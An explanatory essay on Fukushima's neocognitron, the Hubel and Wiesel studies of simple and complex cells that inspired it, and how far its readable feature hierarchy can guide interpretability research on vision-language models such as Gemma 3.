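# The neocognitron as a template for interpreting vision-language models

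## Simple cells, complex cells and vision-language models

The neocognitron is an image-recognition network that the Japanese engineer Kunihiko Fukushima published in 1980. He modelled its two kinds of artificial cell on simple cells and complex cells, two kinds of neuron that the neurophysiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had described in the visual cortex of cats and monkeys. Anyone who has the network's weights can work out from them what each cell responds to. This is far from possible for a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and produces text. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain how trained networks arrive at their outputs, would like to make it possible.

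### Recording from single neurons

Hubel and Wiesel began their work in 1958 in Stephen Kuffler's laboratory in Baltimore. Kuffler had found that the retina's output neurons respond to small round spots of light. In some of these neurons, light on a central disc raises the firing rate and light on the surrounding ring lowers it. Others respond the opposite way. Neurons in the lateral geniculate body, the relay between eye and cortex, behave in much the same way as those in the retina. Hubel and Wiesel planned to extend these measurements to the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes. Older papers call it the striate cortex or area 17.

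Hubel and Wiesel lowered a fine tungsten wire into the cortex of an anaesthetised cat until it picked up the impulses of a single neuron, then shone patterns of light into the cat's eyes and listened for a response. For about a month they made little progress with the spots of light that had worked so well on the retina. Hubel (1981), in *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978*, described how the first real result came by accident. They were sliding a piece of glass with a black dot on it into the projector when the neuron suddenly fired hard. It was responding to the faint, straight shadow that the edge of the glass cast on the retina, not to the dot, and it responded only when that line was within a narrow range of orientations.

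They described such a neuron by its receptive field, the part of the retina, or equally of the visual scene, where light can change the neuron's firing. Charles Sherrington had already used the term for the patch of skin where a touch can set off a reflex, and Keffer Hartline had applied it to the retina, as *A computational theory of visual receptive fields* recounts. Similarly, the receptive field of a unit in a network is the part of the image that can change the unit's activation.

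Hubel and Wiesel (1959), in *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, reported on 45 neurons from 24 cats. They mapped a receptive field by moving a small spot of light around and marking where it raised or lowered the neuron's firing rate. In one neuron, light suppressed firing in a vertical strip about 1° wide and 4° long and increased it in a region on either side. (A little finger at arm's length covers about 1° of visual angle.) Another neuron had the opposite layout, with an excitatory strip between two inhibitory flanks. It responded strongly to a vertical slit of light over the strip, but did not respond to a horizontal slit that crossed the same excitatory centre.

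Their explanation was arithmetic. Light on the excitatory region adds to the response and light on the inhibitory regions subtracts from it. A vertical slit collects only additions; a horizontal one collects a few additions and a larger number of subtractions. Hubel and Wiesel kept to qualitative predictions, but the idea has a natural formula:

$$r = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_p w_p I_p\Big)$$

Here $I_p$ is the light at point $p$, and the weight $w_p$ is positive in the excitatory region and negative in the inhibitory ones. A spot covering the whole field gives roughly zero, as they observed.

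### Simple, complex and hypercomplex cells

Three years later, *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex* (Hubel and Wiesel, 1962) reported on a much larger sample of 303 neurons from 40 cats and classified 233 of them as simple. A simple cell is one whose map of excitatory and inhibitory regions predicts its response to other shapes. It responds best to a bar or edge at one orientation and position, and turning the bar by more than 5 to 10° or shifting it sideways usually reduces the response sharply. The count of 233 may be too high, because Hubel and Wiesel tested 117 of these cells mainly with moving stimuli and acknowledged that some might have proved complex on closer study.

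The other 70 cells were complex. Small spots either failed to excite them or produced mixed responses throughout the field, so Hubel and Wiesel could not draw useful maps and had to find each cell's best stimulus by trial and error. Complex cells depended on orientation as much as simple cells did, but the stimulus did not have to be in an exact position. One complex cell responded to a vertical edge anywhere across about 16° but did not respond when light filled the entire field.

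Hubel illustrated the difference between simple and complex cells with the example of someone looking at a white egg on a dark background. Cells whose fields lie wholly inside the egg are unaffected, because most cortical cells respond poorly to uniform light. Only cells whose fields straddle the egg's border and whose orientation matches the border at that point respond. If the egg shifts slightly without turning, a largely different set of simple cells becomes active, while the set of active complex cells changes much less.

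The third kind, the hypercomplex cell, is also sensitive to length. Its response to a line drops, sometimes to nothing, as the line extends past a certain region at one or both ends, so the cell can signal a corner or the end of a contour. Hubel and Wiesel (1968), in *Receptive Fields and Functional Architecture of Monkey Striate Cortex*, found all three kinds in monkeys. Of 272 macaque neurons, 25 were definitely simple, 177 complex and 53 hypercomplex. Simple cells made up less than a tenth of this sample, compared with about three quarters of the cat sample. Hubel and Wiesel attributed part of this difference to technique, since simple cells are small and hard to isolate and some of their electrode tracks stopped short of the layers that hold most of them.

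The label "hypercomplex" did not last. Other researchers found cells that also had a preferred length but otherwise behaved like simple cells, and by 1981 Hubel preferred to speak of simple and complex cells with "end-stopping".

### How each kind might be built from the one before

These papers became a template for engineers because of two wiring diagrams in the 1962 paper. For the simple cell, Hubel and Wiesel proposed a group of geniculate cells that each respond to a small spot on the retina. The spots lie along a straight line, and all the geniculate cells excite one cortical cell. A bar of light along the line activates the whole group at once and strongly excites the cortical cell, while a bar across the line activates only a few of the group.

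The complex cell takes its inputs from simple cells that share an orientation but have slightly staggered positions. An edge of that orientation anywhere in the region they cover together activates at least one of them, which tends to excite the complex cell. The 1968 paper added a further stage, in which complex cells converge on hypercomplex cells. A hypercomplex cell could be sensitive to length if a complex cell covering the middle of the field excites it while complex cells covering the ends inhibit it.

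The first step in the 1962 scheme produces selectivity, a response to one pattern and not to others. The second produces tolerance, so that the response survives when the pattern moves. Hubel and Wiesel noticed that the second step was odd, since it makes a supposedly higher cell less specific than the cells that feed it. They also saw a possible reason for it. An animal has to recognise a shape wherever it falls on the retina, and keeping thousands of cells for each shape, one for every position, would be wasteful. If complex cells fed a cell of still higher order, that cell could respond to a whole form with some tolerance for its position. The neocognitron is recognisably a working version of this speculation, which took up only a few sentences.

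The evidence for the wiring was indirect. A direct test would have meant recording from a cortical cell and then from each of its inputs in turn, and Hubel and Wiesel wrote that the techniques of the day were hopelessly inadequate for that. They inferred the connections from the shapes of the receptive fields, and from the finding that cells with the same preferred orientation sit together in columns running through the thickness of the cortex, which makes the cells to be connected neighbours. They called the diagrams "obviously tentative" in 1962 and the whole hierarchy "possibly over-simplified" in 1968. By 1981 Hubel considered the scarcity of simple cells in monkeys a major difficulty for the hierarchy.

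### One image's path through Gemma 3

A VLM also turns an image into a response through a series of stages. One example is the version of Gemma 3 with about 4 billion parameters, whose weights anyone can download. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), software first resizes every picture to 896 by 896 pixels. The model then divides the picture into a 64 by 64 grid of 4,096 patches. Each patch contains 588 numbers (14 × 14 pixels × 3 colour channels), which a learned linear map turns into a vector called a patch token.

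The patch tokens then pass through the vision encoder, SigLIP, a network of about 417 million parameters originally trained to match images with their accompanying text. Google DeepMind kept the encoder's weights, and so its features, fixed while training the language model. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how the model averages the encoder's output from the 64 by 64 grid down to 16 by 16, leaving 256 image tokens. Each token nominally represents a square of 56 by 56 pixels, though by this stage it also holds information from elsewhere in the image. A second linear map converts each token to 2,560 numbers, the width of the language model, and the image tokens are placed in the same sequence as the tokens of the user's text. The language model runs this sequence through 34 layers and produces its answer one piece of a word at a time.

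Encoder and language model are both transformers, and each of their layers has two parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron).

Attention moves information between tokens. For each token $i$ the layer computes a weight $a_{ij}$ for every token $j$ within reach, according to how well a vector computed from $i$ matches one computed from $j$. The weights are positive and sum to one. The layer then adds to token $i$ a weighted mixture of what the others hold:

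$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + \sum_j a_{ij} W x_j$$

Several such "heads" run in parallel, each with its own matrix $W$ and weights $a_{ij}$. In Hubel and Wiesel's diagrams, a complex cell has the same inputs whatever the animal is looking at, whereas a transformer recalculates which tokens feed which for every image. In the language model, image tokens can attend to one another in both directions. Five out of every six layers limit attention to a window of 1,024 tokens, but an image takes up only 256, so these layers can still span the whole image.

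The MLP works on each token separately. In this model it expands the token's 2,560 numbers to 10,240, applies a nonlinear function, and reduces the result to 2,560. Each of the 10,240 intermediate values is what people call a "neuron" in a transformer. It is fairly similar to the simple cell in the formula above, since both are a weighted sum followed by something like a threshold, but its inputs are a token's coordinates rather than points of light.

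Each part adds its output to a running vector, called the residual stream, rather than replacing the token. *Talking Heads*, a study of how layers in language models communicate, found that models write features into small subspaces of this stream, from which later layers read them. A feature in layer 20 may therefore draw directly on what layer 3 wrote, without the layers in between having to pass it on. Hubel and Wiesel's series has no such shortcut, because each kind of cell feeds only the next.

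Gemma 3 is for now a better worked example than the newer Gemma 4 because researchers have already started to study its internal workings. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes encoders that use 16-pixel patches and accept images of varying proportions, as well as a 12-billion-parameter model with no vision encoder. That model turns each patch of 48 by 48 pixels into a token with a single matrix multiplication, so any visual feature that takes more than one linear step has to form inside the language model itself.

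### What a readable hierarchy would consist of

Those researchers want a feature hierarchy to have units whose meanings people can name, such as "vertical edge", "wheel" or "sea otter", and links that show how one unit is made from others, such as the curves and spokes that make up "wheel". *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) pursues the first goal by extracting features from the vision encoders of Gemma 3 and another VLM and having each VLM's own language model describe them. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) attempted both goals for the language-model part of Gemma 3 4B. They computed the links automatically but relied on human experts to interpret the features and assemble them into a circuit, partly because a feature that is active on an image token has no accompanying word to indicate its meaning.

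Researchers interpreting a vision-language model (VLM) are in nearly the reverse position of Hubel and Wiesel, who could measure what a cell responded to but had to guess at its inputs. In Gemma 3, every weight is available and a short program can record every activation for any picture, but it is hard to decide which of these numbers, or which combinations of them, to treat as the units. The neocognitron has neither problem, because Fukushima's design specifies the units and how each stage feeds the next. There is some reason to doubt that this design is a good guide to VLMs. Researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of interpretability papers, analyzed several toy transformers and concluded that the architecture called for a rather different approach from the one that had worked on InceptionV1, an image-recognition network whose design is much closer to the neocognitron's.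 It is therefore unclear how far the neocognitron can guide the search for a readable feature hierarchy in a large VLM, and where it would lead researchers to look for things that are not there.

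## How the neocognitron works and why its features can be read

The neocognitron was Fukushima's second attempt at a many-layered network that learns without labels. In most learning networks of the early 1970s, only the last set of connections changed, because nobody knew how to train the earlier ones. In *Cognitron*, Fukushima (1975) proposed training them through local competition. The connection from cell x to cell y grows stronger when x is active and no cell near y responds more strongly than y. Neighbouring cells receive much the same input, so they would otherwise all learn to detect the same pattern. The competition lets one cell learn that pattern and leaves its neighbours free to learn others.

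A serious weakness of the cognitron was that it treated a pattern that had moved as a new pattern. Machines for reading printed characters had similar trouble. Their designers usually centred each character first, which is hard when the character is noisy or distorted. *Neocognitron* (Fukushima, 1980) kept the competition between cells and added groups of cells that have the same weights at different positions, along with a second kind of cell that pools their responses.

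### Layers and cell-planes

The input layer is a grid of cells that stand for the photoreceptors of the retina. Three modules follow, each with a layer of S-cells and then a layer of C-cells. An S-cell has learned input connections and detects one pattern at one place. A C-cell has fixed connections to a group of neighbouring S-cells that all detect the same pattern, and it responds if any of them does.

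Fukushima also took the repetition of this pair from Hubel and Wiesel. In 1965 they had divided hypercomplex cells into a lower and a higher order, and suggested that the higher order draws on the lower much as complex cells draw on simple ones. He had no known circuit to copy for the third module, so he extrapolated. He was encouraged by reports of neurons in the monkey's inferotemporal cortex, a later visual area, that responded to triangles, squares or the silhouette of a monkey's hand almost wherever these appeared. He knew that some findings contradicted the cortical hierarchy, and treated the hierarchy only as an outline of the main flow of information.

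In the version that Fukushima simulated, the input was 16 by 16 pixels and the layers had these sizes:

| Layer | Cortical counterpart | Cells in each plane | Inputs to each cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | simple cells | 16 × 16 | 5 × 5 pixels |
| C1 | complex cells | 10 × 10 | 5 × 5 S-cells of one plane |
| S2 | lower-order hypercomplex cells | 8 × 8 | 5 × 5 positions in all 24 C-planes |
| C2 | higher-order hypercomplex cells | 6 × 6 | 5 × 5 S-cells of one plane |
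| S3 | none known | 2 × 2 | 5 × 5 positions in all 24 C-planes |
| C3 | "grandmother cells", hypothetical neurons that each respond to one person or thing | 1 | 2 × 2 S-cells of one plane |

Every layer after the input has 24 cell-planes. A cell-plane is a grid of cells with the same input weights at different positions, so it acts as one detector applied across the image. Layer S1 has 6,144 cells but only 24 different sets of 25 excitatory weights. The whole network has about 11,000 S-cells and C-cells in total. It has about 29,500 learned parameters, counting each shared weight once. Gemma 3's vision encoder has roughly 14,000 times as many parameters.

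Each cell takes its inputs from a small patch of the layer before, so receptive fields grow with depth. An S-cell in S1 depends on 5 by 5 pixels. A C-cell in C1 pools 5 by 5 of those S-cells, so it depends on 9 by 9 pixels. In the last layer, every cell's receptive field covers the entire input.

### What an S-cell computes

An S-cell compares two quantities. One is a weighted sum of its inputs, as in the formula for the simple cell. The other comes from an inhibitory cell that measures how active the same patch is overall. Writing $x_i$ for the inputs (pixels in the first layer, C-cell outputs in later ones), the inhibitory cell's output is

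$$v=\sqrt{\sum_i c_i x_i^2}$$

and the S-cell's output is

$$u_S=r\cdot\max\left(0,\ \frac{1+\sum_i a_i x_i}{1+\frac{2r}{1+r}\,b\,v}-1\right)$$

The excitatory weights $a_i$ and the inhibitory weight $b$ change with training and are never negative. The $c_i$ are fixed, sum to one and decrease towards the edge of the patch. The designer sets the selectivity $r$ for each layer.

Fukushima had already divided excitation by inhibition in the cognitron. Under his learning rule weights only grow, so with simple subtraction the outputs would have grown without limit. With division, the output depends on the ratio of excitation to inhibition when both are large. The inhibitory cell took a plain average of its inputs in the original cognitron, but it takes a root mean square in the neocognitron, which affects what the S-cell measures.

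### How training stores a pattern

Before training, the excitatory weights are small and give each plane of S-cells a slight preference for a different orientation. The inhibitory weights are zero. Fukushima then shows the network a pattern, and the following happens in each S-layer.

1. The layer contains overlapping "columns", each made up of the S-cells from all 24 planes that lie in one small region. In every column, the cell with the largest output becomes a candidate.
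2. If one plane has several candidates, only the strongest remains. A plane with no candidate learns nothing from this pattern.
3. The winner's weights grow by $\Delta a_i = q\,c_i\,x_i$ and $\Delta b = \tfrac{q}{2}\,v$, where $q$ sets the speed of learning.
4. Every other cell in the winner's plane receives exactly the same changes.

Fukushima (2007), in *Neocognitron*, likened the winning cell to a seed in crystal growth, because the other cells in the plane take its form. He recalled in Asian Scientist's *The Maverick Who Gave Machines The Gift Of Sight* that the seed cell was inspired by experiments on the optic tectum, which receives signals from the retina in fish and amphibians. If half the tectum is missing, the regrowing nerve fibres still connect in the right order, squeezed into the half that remains. In 1980 he acknowledged that nobody knew whether synapses in the brain stay matched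 across positions as they change, or what mechanism could keep them matched.

These rules have a simple consequence for what a trained cell responds to. Suppose an S-cell starts with negligible weights and wins $T$ times with the same pattern $X$. Adding up the changes gives

$$a_i = Tq\,c_iX_i,\qquad b=\tfrac{1}{2}Tq\,\lVert X\rVert,\qquad\text{where } \lVert X\rVert=\sqrt{\sum_i c_iX_i^2}$$

The excitatory weights are now a copy of the pattern, scaled by the fixed $c_i$. When a new input $x$ arrives, the excitation is

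$$E=\sum_i a_ix_i = Tq\sum_i c_iX_ix_i = Tq\,\lVert X\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between input and stored pattern, treating both as vectors and weighting their coordinates by $c_i$. The inhibition is

$$H=\frac{2r}{1+r}\,b\,v=\frac{r}{1+r}\,Tq\,\lVert X\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert$$

because the root mean square $v$ is just $\lVert x\rVert$. The lengths of the two vectors appear in both terms, so they cancel in the ratio $E/H$. Putting both terms into the equation for the S-cell gives

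$$u_S=\frac{H}{1+H}\,\max\big(0,\ (1+r)\cos\theta-r\big)$$

After enough training, $H$ is large and the fraction in front is close to 1, so the output is about $(1+r)\cos\theta-r$, or zero when that value is negative. Fukushima derived an equivalent expression for a later version of the network in *Neocognitron capable of incremental learning* (2004).

A strongly trained S-cell measures how closely the shape of its input matches one stored pattern, largely regardless of brightness. It responds only if the cosine between the input and that pattern exceeds $r/(1+r)$. Fukushima used $r=4$ in the first S-layer, which gives a threshold of 0.8, or an angle of about 37°, and $r=1.5$ in the other two, which gives 0.6, or about 53°. Training changes the strength of the response but not this threshold.

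When a cell has won with several different patterns, the $\cos\theta$ in the formula becomes a weighted average of the input's cosines with those patterns. Patterns that were larger or came up more often get more weight. Suppose a cell has learned two equally strong patterns equally often, and the two share no active inputs. Either pattern alone gives an average of 0.5, which is below both thresholds, so the cell responds to neither. A unit in this network can therefore hardly detect two unrelated things.

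### A three-pixel bar

Take an S-cell in the first layer that has learned a vertical bar three pixels long, and suppose for simplicity that all 25 of the $c_i$ are equal. The cosine between two black-and-white patterns is then the number of pixels they have in common, divided by the square root of the product of their pixel counts. If one of the bar's pixels is missing, the cosine is $2/\sqrt{3\times 2}=0.816$. The strongly trained cell gives these outputs:

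| Input | Cosine with stored bar | Output at r = 4 | Output at r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the same bar | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| the bar with one extra pixel | 0.866 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| the bar with one pixel missing | 0.816 | 0.08 | 0.54 |
| the bar moved one pixel along its length | 0.667 | 0 | 0.17 |
| all 25 pixels lit | 0.346 | 0 | 0 |
| a horizontal bar through the bar's centre | 0.333 | 0 | 0 |
| the bar moved one column sideways | 0 | 0 | 0 |

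An S-cell resembles Hubel and Wiesel's simple cells in many ways, but it has no inhibitory flanks. Its inhibitory cell receives input from the whole patch, so any light in the patch outside the stored bar increases the inhibition without adding to the excitation.

The table shows outputs in the limit of strong training, which the simulated network only approached. With equal $c_i$ and Fukushima's learning speed for the first layer, $q=1$, a cell that has won 20 times with the bar has $H=1.92$ and outputs 0.66 for a perfect match. After 100 wins, it outputs 0.91.

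### How a C-cell keeps responding

Moving the bar one column sideways stops the S-cell from responding, even though a person would hardly notice the change. In *Artificial vision by multi-layered neural networks*, Fukushima (2013) attributes this to the measure of similarity. Two thin patterns can look alike but share no active pixels, in which case their cosine similarity is zero. Blurring the patterns would make them overlap, but blurring the image would destroy the detail that S-cells need. The neocognitron therefore detects local features in the sharp image, then blurs the resulting maps separately for each kind of feature.

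The C-cells do the blurring. When the bar moves one column, the next S-cell in the same plane has the same weights one column over, so it now gives the output that the first one gave before. A C-cell in C1 takes input from 5 by 5 neighbouring S-cells of that plane, with fixed weights $d_j$ that fall off from the centre:

$$u_C=\psi\left(\frac{1+\sum_j d_j\,u_{S,j}}{1+V}-1\right),\qquad \psi(z)=\frac{\max(0,z)}{\alpha+\max(0,z)}$$

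Here $V$ is the same weighted sum averaged over all 24 planes, and $\alpha$, which Fukushima set to 0.5, determines how soon the output levels off. Suppose only the bar's plane is active, the S-cell on the bar gives 1, and $d_j$ is 1 for the central S-cell and 0.8 for the one beside it. With the bar in the centre, $V$ is 1/24 and the C-cell gives 0.65. When the bar moves to the neighbouring S-cell, the C-cell gives 0.60. Its output has dropped by about 8%, although the central S-cell has gone from 1 to 0.

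Through the average $V$, activity in one plane also reduces the output of C-cells in the others. If the weighted sums were equal in all 24 planes, the fraction would be 1 and every C-cell at that position would give zero. A positive output from a C-cell therefore means that its feature is more strongly present in its region than features are on average.

### From features to letters

Fukushima illustrated the next stage with the letter A. Some S-planes in the first layer detect the peak at the top, and others detect the two junctions where the crossbar meets the sides. Further planes detect features that an A lacks at those places, such as certain line ends. An S-cell in the second layer takes input from all 24 C-planes. After training, it responds when the peak and both junctions are present in roughly the right arrangement. Its inhibitory cell reduces the response if the patch contains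 much else.

The formula for the S-cell shows how strict this conjunction is. For simplicity, suppose each of the three features activates one input and all inputs count equally. With $r=1.5$, the cosine is 0.816 if one feature is missing and 0.577 if two are, so the cell needs at least two of the three. With all three present, it keeps responding until six other inputs of the same strength are active. Anyone who knows the weights and what the earlier planes detect could state the cell's rule in a sentence.

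The C-cells that relay a local feature keep responding when it shifts slightly, so the network still recognizes an A with a slightly crooked crossbar. But each stage can tolerate only a small shift without causing errors. If the first C-cells pooled over a very large region, the second layer would respond to a peak and two junctions in almost any arrangement, and the network would classify some scrambled figures as an A. The neocognitron builds up tolerance over three modules, and by the last one this tolerance covers shifts of the whole letter.

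A cell's weights are easiest to interpret in the first S-layer, where dividing each $a_i$ by $c_i$ recovers the stored pattern as a 5 by 5 pixel picture. The teaching page *S-cell function* notes that the correspondence is less obvious in higher layers. A cell in S2 has 600 excitatory weights, which form a 5 by 5 map for each of the 24 first-layer features. To interpret them, one has to know what those features are and allow for the C-cells having blurred their positions. The task is easier because no excitatory weight is negative and the inhibition is the same kind of overall measure for every cell. In a network where any input may have a positive or a negative weight, two large contributions can cancel, so a list of the largest weights can be misleading.

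### The simulation of 1980

Fukushima trained the network on the digits 0 to 4, and learning was almost complete after it had seen each one 20 times at random positions. Each digit activated exactly one of the 24 cells in the last layer, and each of those five cells responded to only one digit. This one-to-one match is partly due to the design, because a single column in layer S3 includes all the S-cells, so only one plane can win each time a digit appears.

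The network recognised digits that Fukushima had moved, stretched, resized, broken up or covered with specks of noise. He published examples of these but no error rate. In a second experiment, the network learned to distinguish the letters X, Y, T and Z, which share several strokes.

The network was much less reliable with all ten digits. It could learn them, but only if Fukushima adjusted the parameters carefully and presented the patterns skilfully, and small changes to either critically affected its performance. He suspected that 24 planes per layer were too few, but his computer did not have enough memory to test more. If he was right, the shortage was probably in the earlier layers, since ten digits need only ten of the 24 cells in the last layer.

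More planes may not have fully solved the problem, because later tests with handwritten digits showed the same sensitivity in a version with four modules. In *Improving the Performance of the Neocognitron*, Lovell, Simon and Tsoi kept the training features and architecture fixed and measured accuracy on 400 digits. Changing only how steeply the fixed weights $c$ and $d$ fall off from the centre moved accuracy from 52.5% to 61.5%. Equal weights, as in the bar example, gave 60%. Selectivity mattered at least as much. When $r$ in the second module was very low, nearly everything activated the cells, and the network put all the digits in the same class. Because the network could also reject a digit, the settings with the fewest errors (15.75%) did not give the most correct answers.

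Lovell, Downs and Tsoi (1995) concluded that the neocognitron could not match other digit classifiers of the time. They blamed its dependence on selectivity settings and training data that a person has to choose, not the general idea of extracting features in a hierarchy. Their results also suggested that the network failed to use the features that distinguish one digit from another. This matters for interpretability because a cell can be readable without detecting anything that helps with the task.

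### Fukushima's later revisions

Fukushima revised the network for more than thirty years, and some of his revisions affect how readable it is. One was to the order in which layers learn, which matters because a later feature keeps its meaning only if the earlier features it depends on keep theirs. A cell in S2 stores a pattern of activity in C1. If the first module then changes quickly, the same image produces a different pattern in C1, and the S2 cell may permanently stop responding. Fukushima called these garbage cells. Most of his versions from around 2000 avoided them by finishing each layer before starting the next. The incremental-learning version of 2004 let all layers learn at once, and its inhibitory cells adjusted for how long each earlier plane had existed.

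He also changed how S-cells learn. In 1980 he had written that competition would prevent two planes from detecting the same feature. He later introduced a rule that deletes an S-cell and its plane if the cell responds to a training pattern, but more weakly than the winner. This suggests that duplicates did appear. The simplest rule, add-if-silent, creates a new plane whenever no S-cell in a region responds to a training pattern. The new cells copy that one pattern and never change again, which makes them even easier to interpret than the S-cells of 1980.

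Another change, by contrast, made single cells harder to interpret. During training, a high threshold ensures that each training pattern activates roughly one S-cell. When Fukushima kept the threshold that high for recognition, a slight deformation of the input silenced one cell and activated another, so the next layer received a completely different signal. From the 1990s he therefore lowered the threshold in the intermediate layers after training. Several S-cells then jointly represent each feature, and most of them keep responding if it changes slightly. This usually improved recognition. Each S-cell still has one stored pattern, but a single cell's response no longer shows which pattern is present.

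By 2013 the network had four modules instead of three, and its last stage learned from labelled examples. Its S-cells now subtracted the inhibition, which made them more robust to background noise. The network still had difficulty when two objects appeared together. Fukushima had built an extended network for such images in 1987, in which signals from the last layer travel back down and strengthen the responses to one object at a time.

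### Five commitments

Given this design, someone who inspects the network should find the five properties listed below. The wiring guarantees the second, third and fourth before any training. The first and last depend on what the network learns and on how the designer sets the selectivity, so they can fail more easily.

1. Each unit stands for one pattern. Competition gives different patterns to different planes, and the inhibitory cell silences an S-cell whose input does not resemble what it has stored. A unit that responds strongly to several unrelated patterns would break this commitment.

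2. Each unit has a bounded receptive field, which grows with depth. This follows from the small patch of the previous layer from which every cell takes its inputs. Changing the image outside the receptive field cannot affect the cell at all.

3. The same detector exists at every position. The cell-plane secures this, because any change to the winner's weights applies to all the other cells in the plane. If a pattern moves, a different cell in the same plane should respond to it in the same way.

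4. Selectivity and tolerance come from separate steps. S-cells provide the first with learned weights, and C-cells provide the second by pooling S-cells that already agree on the pattern. It should therefore be possible to find pairs of units with the same preferred pattern, one sensitive to its exact position and the other much less so.

5. Later features consist of earlier ones, combined by weights that a person can read. An S-cell's excitatory weights are a copy of the activity it has learned, and they connect only to the layer immediately before it, so its feature can be traced back to the pixels one layer at a time. Removing one of the earlier features should weaken the later one by an amount that the weights predict.

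## How well the hierarchy model describes the visual cortex

In 1980, Fukushima offered the neocognitron as a "working hypothesis" about some of the brain's mechanisms for recognising patterns. He did not believe it copied the cortex accurately. He wrote that Hubel and Wiesel's hierarchy "does not hold in its original form", giving the example of complex cells that receive connections directly from the lateral geniculate body instead of through simple cells. He left it to later work to bring the design into line with what physiologists were finding. The shared weights were more of a guess, as he knew of no biological mechanism for them.

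The direct connections are probably the smaller problem. Physiologists have also found that cortical cells with direct geniculate input are simple, and *A Multi-Stage Model for Fundamental Functional Properties in Primary Visual Cortex* uses this result to justify its first stage. The main route may therefore still run through simple cells to complex cells, with the direct connections as a shortcut. Later experiments raised harder questions, starting with whether simple and complex cells are distinct types.

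### Two classes or a continuum

Hubel and Wiesel classified cells by looking at their receptive-field maps. Most later researchers have instead used a number, the modulation ratio F1/F0, which they measure by drifting a grating of light and dark bars across the neuron's receptive field. F0 is the neuron's mean firing rate, and F1 is the amplitude of the part of the response that rises and falls once for each light-dark pair of bars. Simple cells have a high ratio because they fire in bursts, while complex cells fire at a fairly steady rate and have a low one. *Pooling strategies in V1 can account for the functional and structural diversity* gives the usual dividing line as 1. The simple-cell formula given earlier, a weighted sum cut off at zero, produces a ratio of π/2 (about 1.57).

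In 1991 Bernt Skottun and colleagues pooled the ratios of 1,061 cat cells from five laboratories and 513 monkey cells from two. The histograms had two humps, and nearly all cells with a ratio above 1 were also simple by the older tests. This looked like good evidence for two classes. The neuroscientist Bruno Olshausen included the histograms and the finding about the older tests in his 2004 slides, *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?*

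Ferenc Mechler and Dario Ringach argued in 2002 that the dip could be a by-product of the way neurons fire. A neuron's membrane potential varies smoothly, but the neuron spikes only when the potential exceeds a threshold. The effect appears in a series of hypothetical cells that differ by equal steps. Suppose each cell's potential peaks at 12 mV above rest, the threshold is 6 mV above rest, and the firing rate is proportional to the excess over the threshold.

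| Mean depolarisation (mV) | Swing around the mean (mV) | Swing divided by mean | F1/F0 of the spikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 3 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.50 | 1.32 |
| 7 | 5 | 0.71 | 1.48 |
| 6 | 6 | 1.00 | 1.57 |

The spike ratio changes fastest just below 1 and slowly above 1.3. A population spaced evenly along this row would therefore still show a gap in spike ratios near the dividing line and a cluster at the upper end.

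Recordings from inside neurons later supported the argument by showing that the distribution of ratios has two peaks when computed from spikes and one when computed from membrane potential. The simulation in *A comprehensive data-driven model of cat primary visual cortex* (2024) reproduces both distributions. The ratio also depends on the stimulus. *Synaptic Basis for Contrast-Dependent Shifts in Functional Identity in Mouse V1* reports that the responses of complex cells in mice become more modulated, like those of simple cells, when the grating has lower contrast. Earlier work had found the same in cats and monkeys.

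The labels still have some use. In *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?*, a review whose contributors openly disagree with one another, Carandini and colleagues (2005) pointed out that cells at the simple end of the continuum lie in different cortical layers from those at the complex end. This anatomical gradient gives some support to Hubel and Wiesel's model, but less to a network in which every cell belongs wholly to one type or the other.

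### The energy model of complex cells

The standard mathematical account of a complex cell is the energy model, which Edward Adelson and James Bergen published in 1985. It uses two filters, $k_1$ and $k_2$, each resembling the receptive field of a simple cell. They have the same orientation and the same spacing between light and dark stripes, but the stripes of one are a quarter of a cycle further along. The cell's response to an image $s$ is

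$$R=(k_1\cdot s)^2+(k_2\cdot s)^2$$

For a grating, the first filter gives $A\cos\varphi$ and the second $A\sin\varphi$, where $\varphi$ depends on the position of the bars. The squares add up to $A^2$, which doesn't depend on that position. Turning the grating away from the preferred orientation makes $A$ smaller, so the cell is still selective for orientation.

Simple cells can still supply this sum of two squared filter outputs. Because $x^2=\max(0,x)^2+\max(0,-x)^2$, it equals the summed output of four simple cells that square their output, two for each filter, with opposite preferences for light and dark. But these four cells differ from the inputs of a C-cell, which all detect the same pattern at neighbouring positions. A complex cell responds equally well to a light bar and a dark bar on a grey background, while a C-cell that pools detectors of light bars does not respond to the dark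 one. Real complex cells therefore tolerate a change in the pattern itself as well as a change in its position.

To test the energy model, researchers show a neuron tens of thousands of images and collect those that come just before a spike. They look for patterns whose strength varies unusually in this collection. Most complex cells in the cat yielded two such patterns, each like a simple cell's receptive field, about a quarter of a cycle apart. The researchers could predict a cell's preferred orientation from these patterns to within 3.6° on average. This match is weaker evidence for the energy model than it seems, because the method looks for squared terms, which make up the model. However, neural networks trained to imitate complex cells tended towards the same arrangement without having the squares built in.

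Monkey cells were more complicated. Some had additional excitatory patterns, as expected if the cell pooled several subunits at shifted positions, which would make it closer to Fukushima's C-cell. They also had suppressive patterns, which mostly acted by dividing the response.

### How much of the response the models predict

The classical account of simple cells has a good defence in the same review. A map of a cell's excitatory and inhibitory regions predicts its best orientation and its best stripe width accurately. It does worse on stimuli that are not the best ones, and makes the cell look less selective than it is. Most of this error disappears once the model includes two further steps, which David Heeger put together in 1992. The cell squares whatever part of its weighted sum $L_i$ is positive, and the activity of the other cells that look at the same part of the scene divides the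 result:

$$r_i=\frac{\max(0,L_i)^2}{\sigma^2+\sum_j \max(0,L_j)^2}$$

The constant $\sigma$ keeps the response small when contrast is low. The neocognitron's S-cells and C-cells also divide by a measure of overall activity, so in this respect Fukushima's design models cortex better than he could have known. Heeger's former collaborators later proposed a different biological mechanism for the division but kept nearly the same arithmetic.

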